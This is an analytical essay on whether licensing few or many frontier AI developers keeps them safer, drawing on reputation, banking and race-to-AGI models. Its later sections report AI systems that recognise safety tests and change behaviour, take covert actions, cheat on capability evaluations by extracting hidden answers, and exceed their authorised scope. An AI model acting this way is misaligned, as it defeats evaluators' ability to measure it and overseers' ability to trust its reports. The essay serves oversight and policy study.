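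In Bar-Isaac's model, one firm chooses its quality while its rivals always supply high quality. If the firm loses its reputation, it can still sell as a low-quality producer. Additional rivals make that fallback less attractive, but they also reduce what a good reputation earns. In one of his examples, the firm maintains high quality only if it has between three and roughly two dozen rivals. His formulas imply that with one rival, losing its reputation costs the firm about 5% of its annual profit. With ten rivals it costs about 15%, but annual profit is only an eighth of what it was with one. The example shows that the best number of firms can lie somewhere between one and very many, but its margins are too small to indicate how many a real market should have.

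### The condition for a licensee to stay safe

Customers cannot judge a developer's catastrophic risk, so in a licensing system the regulator has to do the punishing. Suppose a developer earns $\pi$ a year while it stays safe and would save $k$ by cutting safety for a year. With probability $p$ the regulator finds out and takes away the licence from the following year. The discount factor $\delta$ is what one unit of next year's profit is worth today. Losing the licence costs the developer $\pi$ in every later year, which today is worth

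$$\delta\pi+\delta^2\pi+\delta^3\pi+\dots=\frac{\delta\pi}{1-\delta}.$$

The developer stays safe if the chance of losing this amount outweighs the saving:

$$\frac{\delta\,p\,\pi}{1-\delta}\ge k.$$

Under the same condition, a developer also gains nothing by cutting safety every year. The condition is a form of Shapiro's premium. With $\delta=1/(1+r)$, it becomes $\pi\ge rk/p$, so the annual profit must be at least the interest on the saving divided by the chance of detection.

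For example, suppose $\delta = 0.9$, $k = 4$, and the licensees equally share total industry earnings of 12 a year. The table gives the expected loss from cutting safety. A developer stays safe if that loss is at least 4.

| Licensed developers | Annual profit of each | Expected loss if $p=0.2$ | Expected loss if $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 21.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
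| 5 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

If the regulator has a one in five chance of catching a developer that cuts safety, developers comply when there are five or fewer of them. If the chance is one in twenty, a developer complies only when it has no rivals. This argument for issuing few licences therefore gets stronger as the regulator gets worse at finding out what developers do.

The example keeps total profit at 12 regardless of the number of developers, but competition normally reduces it. In the Cournot model from the benchmark, each of $n$ developers earns $4/(n+1)^2$ of a monopolist's profit. Three developers earn 3 each and still comply, but four earn 1.92 each and do not. In a price war like the one Kranton describes, even two might not comply.

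The saving from cutting safety is also the same for every developer, large or small. This is reasonable for costs that arise once per model, such as testing it before release. Other costs, such as monitoring for misuse, grow with the number of users. If all safety costs grew this way, a developer with a fifth of the market would save only a fifth as much by cutting them as a developer with the whole market. Its profit would shrink in the same proportion, so the condition would no longer depend on the number of licences.

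A standard that the regulator can verify lowers $k$. If tests that hold up in court cover half of what a developer could save by cutting safety, $k$ falls from 4 to 2 and up to ten developers comply. Verifiable standards therefore let the regulator issue more licences, as in Fleckinger's model.

### Would the regulator really revoke the only licence?

The argument so far favors a sole developer as the safest choice at either level of detection, but it assumes that the regulator would carry out its threat to shut the developer down. If hospitals, banks and government offices all run on one company's models, a shutdown would hurt everyone who uses them. The regulator may well prefer to accept an apology and a new safety plan, and a developer that expects this has little to lose by cutting safety.

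Suppose the regulator revokes a sole developer's licence in only one detected case in ten, but always revokes the licence of a developer that has rivals. With $p$ at 0.2, the monopolist's expected loss drops from 21.6 to 2.2 and it no longer complies, while developers in a market of two to five do. To keep the monopolist compliant, the regulator would have to revoke its licence in at least 19% of detected cases. If $p$ is 0.05, no developer complies under this policy, whether the regulator licenses one or ten.

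This is Hörner's argument with the regulator in the customer's place. A second developer makes the threat of revocation credible because users can switch to it. Further developers add less credibility, and the regulator has to be stricter when there are more of them. It must revoke the licence in at least 93% of the cases it detects if there are five developers, compared with 37% if there are two.

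Several developers may also be hard to punish if they all skip the same precaution. Acharya and Yorulmazer made this point about banks in *Too Many to Fail* (2007). A regulator can let one bank fail because the others can take it over, but it tends to rescue them if many fail together, and this gives banks a reason to take similar risks. AI developers that did this could likewise expect the regulator not to close them all.

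A regulator with one licensee has alternatives to closing it. It could suspend the company's right to release new models while letting existing services continue. In the example with $p$ at 0.2, a two-year loss of profits after each detected cut would deter a monopolist, since the expected loss is 4.1. One of five developers has so little profit to lose that the suspension would have to last 25 years. (This assumes the company loses all its profit during the suspension. It would lose less if it kept selling its older models.) The regulator could also force the owners to sell. Users would keep the service, and the owners would lose their rent if the terms of the sale passed it to the new owner. The regulator would need to find another company able to run the business, though not necessarily one that already holds a frontier licence.

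### Punishing without proof

The condition leaves out a legal difficulty, because revoking a licence without proof is as open to appeal as a fine. The regulator therefore needs a decision it can take without proving a breach, such as whether to renew an expired licence.

Economists study such arrangements as relational contracts, informal agreements that each side keeps because it values the continuing relationship. Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009), in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, apply the idea to a repeat buyer who decides how many suppliers may bid. Open bidding helps the buyer find the cheapest supplier, but it leaves the winner with little future profit to lose. When quality that no contract can specify matters enough, the buyer does better by restricting bidding to a few trusted suppliers. These suppliers earn a rent, which they lose if they disappoint the buyer and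 it stops dealing with them.

Cesi, Iozzi and Valentini (2009), in *Regulating unverifiable quality by fixed-price contracts*, observe that a regulator dealing with a single firm cannot make this threat. In their model, the regulator can see quality but cannot prove it, and she controls the firm's price. She allows a profitable price as long as the firm delivers the quality she asked for, and cuts the price in every later period if it falls short. The firm cannot contest the cut in court, because the contract never promised it the higher price.

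How well the informal agreement works depends on how much the firm cares about the future. In one of Cesi and colleagues' numerical examples, the regulator's ideal quality is 0.50, and the firm would supply none without the agreement. The best agreement achieves 0.28 if the firm's discount factor is 0.5, and 0.46 if it is 0.9. The more patient firm also needs a smaller profit to keep its side of the agreement. Since more frequent price reviews have the same effect as greater patience, Cesi and colleagues recommend short regulatory periods. They also find that if the firm would still make money after the price cut, the regulator cannot reach the ideal outcome however patient the firm is.

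An AI regulator might limit how soon a developer may release its next model or how much computing power it may use, though it probably would not set prices. It could tighten these limits gradually, and a sole developer would find that threat more believable than a threat of closure. Short licence terms would follow the advice on frequent reviews, but they would help little if the regulator needs years to notice a problem.

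If a regulator can punish a company without proof, an official could use that power against a company that criticised the government. A sole developer with a rent of 12 a year to protect can spend some of it on safety, but it can also spend it on lobbying the people who decide whether to renew its licence.

### Theory from banking

Banks present a similar problem, because a bank's owners know more about the risk of its loans than depositors or supervisors do. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models banks that choose between prudent loans and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but earns the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the state pays the depositors and the bank loses its licence. A bank stays prudent if its future profits, called its franchise value, are worth more than the extra income from gambling.

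Suppose a bank lends only its depositors' money and has a discount factor of 0.9. It can make prudent loans that return 8%, or gamble on loans that return 15% with probability 0.8 and otherwise lose everything. The formula of Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz implies that the bank stays prudent as long as it pays depositors no more than 5.2%, which leaves it a margin of at least 2.8 percentage points. If competition for deposits pushes the rate above 5.2%, the bank does better by gambling.

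The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which makes owners put in more of their own money, to be lost if the bank fails. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz find that this gives owners more to lose today but, because capital is expensive, also lowers the bank's future profits, and with them its franchise value. They conclude that capital requirements work better when combined with a ceiling on deposit rates, which directly protects the bank's profit margin.

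An AI regulator could similarly ask each licensee to deposit a bond, which the licensee would forfeit along with its licence. In the earlier example with $p$ at 0.2, a sixth developer would comply if it posted a bond of about 2.2, slightly more than a year's profit. With ten developers, each would need a bond of about 10, more than eight years' profit. Bonds can therefore replace rents up to a point, which lets the regulator license more developers. But seizing a bond without proof is probably harder to defend in court than declining to renew a licence.

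Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that models of this kind leave out the borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges more for its loans. Borrowers who pay more interest keep less of the gain from a safe project, so they pick a riskier one that pays more if it succeeds. In their model, more banks therefore mean cheaper loans, more careful borrowers and safer banks, which reverses the usual conclusion that competition makes banks riskier. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added that lower interest rates also reduce the income from repaid loans, which banks use to cover their losses. With both effects, the risk of failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

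Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz's model better fits dangers that an AI developer creates itself, for instance by training an AI system carelessly or guarding it badly. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument would apply if higher prices made customers use AI more recklessly. That could happen if, for example, a company that pays a high price for AI saves money on the staff who check its output, but the link between price and recklessness seems weaker than the one between interest rates and a borrower's choice of project.

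### When the harm is larger than the company

The most a company can lose as punishment is everything it has. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who might cause more harm than their assets could cover treat the harm as if it were only as large as their assets, and so take too little care.

In the running example, a monopolist's future profits are worth 108 today and those of one of five developers are worth 21.6. Suppose a catastrophe would cause harm of 10,000, and that spending 4 on safety would lower its probability by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 100 to society. If the only penalty for a catastrophe is losing the business, the reduction is worth 1.08 to the monopolist and about 0.22 to one of five developers, so neither will spend the 4. The monopolist has five times as much to lose, as the rent models predict, but its future profits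 would have to be worth 400 for it to take this precaution out of self-interest.

The threat of revocation can still work, because a regulator can revoke the licence before a catastrophe happens. If the regulator has a one in five chance of noticing the missing precaution each year, the monopolist's expected loss from revocation is 21.6, twenty times its expected loss from the catastrophe itself. Rents can therefore protect the public from catastrophes only to the extent that somebody outside the company can notice carelessness before it does harm.

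The threat of losing a licence is weaker when the loss is delayed. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputations work imperfectly because they reward quality only after a lag. In the example with $p$ at 0.2, suppose a developer that cuts safety loses its licence after five years instead of one. It can keep cutting safety in the meantime, and it discounts the eventual loss more heavily. At most two developers then comply, compared with five with a one-year delay.

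A careful developer may also lose its future profits because another developer is careless. The government might shut down the whole industry after a catastrophe at one company. A 5% annual chance of this would make future profits worth less and reduce the number of developers that comply from five to three. The chance of a shutdown probably grows with the number of developers, so an extra licence can weaken existing licence holders' incentive to comply, even if the new developer takes none of their customers.

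Klein and Leffler pointed out that future profits cannot deter a firm from cheating if everyone knows when it will stop selling. In its last year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who foresee this will not pay a premium that year. The firm then has no future premium to protect in the year before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end date weakens the deterrent less, because the firm may still have future sales to lose. But a developer that expects a rival's next model to take most of its customers has little future profit to lose by cutting safety.

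## How does a race to be first change the comparison?

The threat of losing future profits makes a licensee careful when it already expects to earn them. If the first company to build a sufficiently powerful model will take most of the market, no developer can count on those profits yet, and a developer may have to cut safety to win them. A sole licensee has nobody to race against, so a race gives the regulator another reason to prefer one licence to two. The effect of a third or a tenth licence is less clear.

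### Trading safety for a better place

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c-s$, builds the AI, which works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

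A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At $e=1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at $e=0$, a team doesn't mind who wins. Enmity is low when teams fear a disaster far more than losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same $s$. Each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability $1/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

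$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

With $n$ teams, the probability of disaster is $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. An extra team doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it reduces the expected loss, because cutting safety puts a team's own win at risk and each team is now less likely to win.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at maximum enmity. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which at $\mu=1$ is enough for the weakest possible team to catch up with the strongest. At $\mu=10$, ability matters much more than recklessness.

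| Probability of disaster | $\mu=1$: two teams | five teams | $\mu=2$: two teams | five teams | $\mu=10$: two teams | five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Each knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when $\mu=10$ and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With $\mu=1$ and no information, halving enmity cuts the risk from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five.

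When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second-strongest. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the average lead at $\mu=1$ falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

Knowing how far apart the teams are is dangerous here partly because the smallest lead decides the race. In a preliminary draft from 2022, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager model a race in which luck also affects who wins. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but still cut corners when they learn they are level. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is nearly decisive.

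### The critical number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

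The abstract and summary give these results without equations. The following example produces the same pattern, but it is not the paper's own model. The prize is worth 3 to the winner, and every developer loses 2 if there is a catastrophe. Each developer puts a share $a$ of its resources into speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability $a$. If the developers put all their combined resources into speed, AGI would take a year on average. Developers discount the future at 10% a year.

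Winning is worth $3(1-a)-2a=3-5a$ to a developer. Moving a little more money into speed makes winning more likely but makes the AI riskier, which subtracts another $5a$. The developer weighs the net gain, $3-10a$, against the value of the race, which is what it would get by carrying on as before. Developers therefore increase $a$ until the value of the race equals $3-10a$.

| Developers sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Value of the race to each |
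|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.1 years | 1.35 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.9 years | 0.43 |
| 3 | 29% | 3.4 years | 0.10 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.3 years | −0.07 |
| 10 | 34% | 3.0 years | −0.37 |

The critical number of developers in this example is two plus the prize divided by the loss, or 3.5. With four developers, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI, but none drops out, because sitting out while the other three race is worth −0.43, much worse than the −0.07 from racing. A larger catastrophe lowers the critical number. If the loss were 4 instead of 2, it would be 2.75, and even three developers would race to build AGI, though each would prefer that nobody built it.

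Most of the added risk comes with the second licence. Going from one developer to two adds ten percentage points to the risk, and going from four to ten adds three. A regulator that cuts the number of licences from five to three because it fears a race should expect a modest reduction in risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer developers than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the example, doubling each developer's resources lowers the risk from 25.7% to 24.7% when there are two, and raises it from 33.7% to 34.3% when there are ten. More resources end the race sooner, so its expected outcome matters more to developers today. They can be patient if that outcome is good, but if it is bad they have more reason to get ahead of rivals who may cause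 a catastrophe first. Limits on computing power could therefore make a small field slightly less safe, though they would still delay AGI.

### Mergers, commitments and a cautious public developer

The abstract lists consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry as policies that can improve welfare in some environments. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

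The Harris School's summary also reports that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer path, because its competitors should respond by slowing down. In the example with two developers, if one commits to spending 22.5% on speed instead of 25.7%, the other lowers its share to 25.0%. The race becomes worth slightly more to the developer that made the commitment (0.44 instead of 0.43) and noticeably more to its rival (0.50), so each would prefer the other to commit first. The rival has to believe the promise, which is hard when nobody can verify how much a developer spends on safety.

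For the same reason, the other developers would have to trust the public developer to be careful. If a third private developer of the same size joined the two, bringing its own resources, the risk would rise from 26% to 29%. Adding a public developer of that size that put only 10% into speed would instead lower the risk to 24%. According to the summary, private competitors would also become more cautious. In the example, losing to a perfectly safe public developer is worth 0, which is better than continuing the race only if continuing has a negative value. Such a developer therefore makes the others more cautious only when the number of developers is above the critical number.

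Rivals respond in a similar way in a model built around computing power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows laboratories from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power goes to making models more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Slower progress gives safety research more time. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the industry's total hazard by at least

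$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and $\pi$ the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. The first term grows with $N$ because each laboratory counts only its own $1/N$ of the hazard. The second is what it could take from its rivals by arriving earlier.

| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capabilities | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
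|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number under a common limit on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $\kappa$ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so these figures are not forecasts. If the risk with three laboratories is set at 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to 4%. The figures for one laboratory follow from the formula, because with $N=1$ only $r$ is left and the laboratory chooses what a common limit would impose.

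If a regulator could enforce a speed limit, the race would therefore give it no reason to issue fewer licences. If only one laboratory adopts the limit while the other two race, those two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common limit achieves. When all three laboratories are running at nearly the same pace and one slows slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is less than three times what each surviving laboratory keeps anyway.

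A rule on safety spending reduces risk less than a rule on speed. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the three laboratories move all their remaining computing power into capabilities, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

### Releasing a model before it is worth the risk

Developers also have to decide when a model is ready to release. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who can each deploy an AGI worth $V$ at a cost $I$. The AGI is safe with probability $\pi$, in which case the player who came second gets a share $S$ of the value. If it is unsafe, both players lose $D$, whoever deployed it.

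The expected loss $(1-\pi)D$ appears in the payoff from going first and also in the payoff from going second, so it cancels when a player compares the two. Going first is better as soon as $V$ exceeds

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi},$$

and $D$ has dropped out. Deployment is worth its risks to the player only when $V$ exceeds

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\,\pi}.$$

If $I=1$, $\pi=0.8$ and the second player gets nothing, each player wants to go first once the AGI is worth 1.25. But deployment makes sense for the player only once the AGI is worth 3.75 if $D=10$, or 26.25 if $D=100$. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The gap widens as the catastrophe gets worse, and closes if the loser keeps enough of the value, which is 40% when $D=10$.

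A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival deploys even earlier. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, a $D$ of 10 lowers its threshold from 1.25 to 0.63, and a $D$ of 20 lowers it to zero. Fear of catastrophe then speeds up the race, because the developer believes that deploying first protects the world from a less safe rival.

The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes the rival would deploy instead, with the same risk. If the rival would also wait, both avoid the danger for the time being, and the size of the catastrophe affects the decision again.

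### Rivals that can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this possibility in a model where two firms advance a technology. The further they go, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and a firm that stops cannot restart. At some point the risk outweighs what a firm could gain by going further, even if its rival has already stopped. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. The same argument holds for any number of firms, since each one that stops can count on all the others to follow.

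That would make the number of licences much less important, but it requires firms to learn quickly when a rival stops and to trust each other to stop. If a firm learns of a rival's stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh analyse trust between two firms only, but trust is probably harder to achieve with more licences. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being one that never stops, a developer with one rival has a 5% chance of facing such an opponent, and a developer with four rivals has a 19% chance of facing at least one.

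In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and restart. The danger now depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. Firms race when disaster is unlikely, stay level with the threshold out of self-interest when it is likely enough, and can settle into either pattern in between. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and the annual risk is constant while they are ahead of the threshold. The paper's formulas then imply that both firms do better by staying level with the threshold than by racing once the annual risk exceeds 5%. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that secretly races can build a long lead before anyone responds.

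This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know least, because the two models concern different knowledge. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and learn only how able their rivals are, which tells them how much they could gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see what their rivals are doing and can react. A regulator that wants developers to restrain one another should therefore publish whether they have slowed down. It has less reason to publish how close each is to the next breakthrough, though the same inspection may reveal both.

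### How well the assumptions fit AI

All the race models depend on a prize that goes mainly to the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gains from racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A smaller or less certain prize changes the results substantially. If a month's lead matters half as much as Gan assumes, the risk with three laboratories falls from 75% to 49%. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the rewards of moving first can cause premature release, but that firms may also hold back because coming second lets them learn from their rivals' experiments.

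In the example, the risk is almost the same whether new developers share a fixed pool of resources or bring their own. With four developers sharing the pool, the risk is 30.7%. If two developers become four and the newcomers' resources double the total, the risk is 30.8%, but AGI arrives after 1.6 years on average instead of 3.3. For AI, extra licences would probably both add resources and spread existing ones more thinly, because new companies raise new money but also compete for the same researchers and chips.

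The third assumption, that safety work slows a developer down, is true of only some safety work. Computing power used for testing is not available for training. But a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. When the same work makes a model both safer and more useful, a developer can't get ahead by neglecting it.

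Adding competitors increases the danger in some race models but not all. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. All players end up equally reckless in that model, so the reason may be that each additional competitor lowers every player's chance of winning the prize without reducing the harm each would suffer in a disaster. The models' results are much more consistent for the change from one developer to two than for the change from two to five.

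### What developers did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in their first paper. Both answers fit a race in which each developer wants to slow down only if the others do.

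In February Anthropic rewrote the policy under which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict when capabilities are public, since the leader in their model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also resembles the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leading firm pauses while the trailing firm continues. If other developers follow the same rule, a licensing authority that admits more companies of similar strength will see fewer pauses, because no company will have much of a lead.

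Amodei called in September for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The models predict such calls from firms that would gain from a common limit, and Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about companies that ask for regulation. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits, which could also explain the calls. A firm can easily make a public statement for either reason.

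The commitments that followed were narrower than the call. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect a rival to match a commitment in this way, but both pledges concerned inspection, and neither company committed to slowing down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, provides for controls and audits but does not limit speed either. Gan concludes that it leaves each laboratory's incentive to race essentially unchanged.

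The pauses in training are harder to reconcile with the models. In Tan's model, a shared danger does not make a developer in a race hold back. An earlier version, *The Suicide Region* (2025), predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the players stand to gain or lose. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after a further incident, it paused other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition that did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

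A short pause may put a developer at little disadvantage in the race. With Gan's value for $\kappa$, arriving two weeks later lowers a developer's odds against each rival by only 3 or 4%, while a delay of a year would cut them by about 60%. The harm was also not shared in the way the models assume, because an intrusion that investigators can trace to one company exposes that company to lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. That gives the company its own reason to stop and repair the fault. Tan likewise finds that enough private liability removes the incentive to deploy too early. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a developer would slow down for months over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, or over a shortcut that nobody outside the company had noticed.

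## Which parts of a frontier developer's safety can outsiders check?

A regulator cannot deter a shortcut that no outsider will ever notice. In the running example, five developers complied when the regulator had a one in five chance of catching a shortcut, but when the chance was one in twenty, a developer complied only if it had no competitors. In practice, the chance varies with the type of shortcut. A regulator can find out in a day whether a company has published a document, but it may never learn how a model would behave in a situation that nobody has tried.

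The table sorts the parts of a developer's safety into four groups by what an outsider can find out about them. This is a working classification for this comparison, not one that regulators or evaluators use, and some items could fit in two groups.

| Group | Examples | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Published policies, tests run, incidents reported on time | Whether it happened, with evidence fit for a court |
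| Measurable but open to gaming | Refusal rates, tests for dangerous capabilities | A number, which may not hold outside the test |
| Visible only from inside | Security, use of unreleased models, staffing of safety work | Little, unless the company grants access |
| Not yet measurable by anyone | Whether a model's aims will hold in new conditions | Nothing conclusive, and the developer knows little more |

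### Records an auditor can check

Outsiders can most easily check the documents a developer publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers nine AI companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had published a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

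An auditor could also check when a model was tested and whether the company released the version it tested, without relying on the company's word. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely. Google DeepMind acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the safety tests and the release, and not mentioning them in the model's summary document. An auditor could use access logs to see when staff received a model. To see whether the released version was the one tested, the auditor could use a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights.

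A regulator can prove that a company broke a safety commitment only if the commitment was precise. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. This makes it hard to show that a company has violated its framework, even though it is easy to verify that the framework exists.

### Tests that a model can recognise

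A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and it depends on how persistently testers try to get a harmful answer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's results, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A developer that tries each harmful question once will therefore report a higher refusal rate than a persistent attacker would find.

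Models can also tell when they are being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human judges reached 92%. According to a December 2026 news item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

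Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 on training that discourages a model from secretly breaking rules. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. The paper also reports that models act covertly less often when they reason that someone is testing them. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because the model became better at recognising tests, and it could behave worse in ordinary use.

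A model can distort a capability test too, without its developer intending it. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

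| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, so even which company is ahead depends on the scoring rule. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied partly on results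 OpenAI supplied.

### What only insiders see

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also asked companies how many technical staff work on safety research. Z.ai was the only one to give a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but did not say how large they were.

A duty to disclose would let outsiders verify some of what is now hidden about a developer's safety, but not all of it. If a regulator required the company to produce payroll records, they would prove how many people work on safety. Security culture is harder to check because no record would prove that managers listen to those people, and even employees have to rely on their own judgement.

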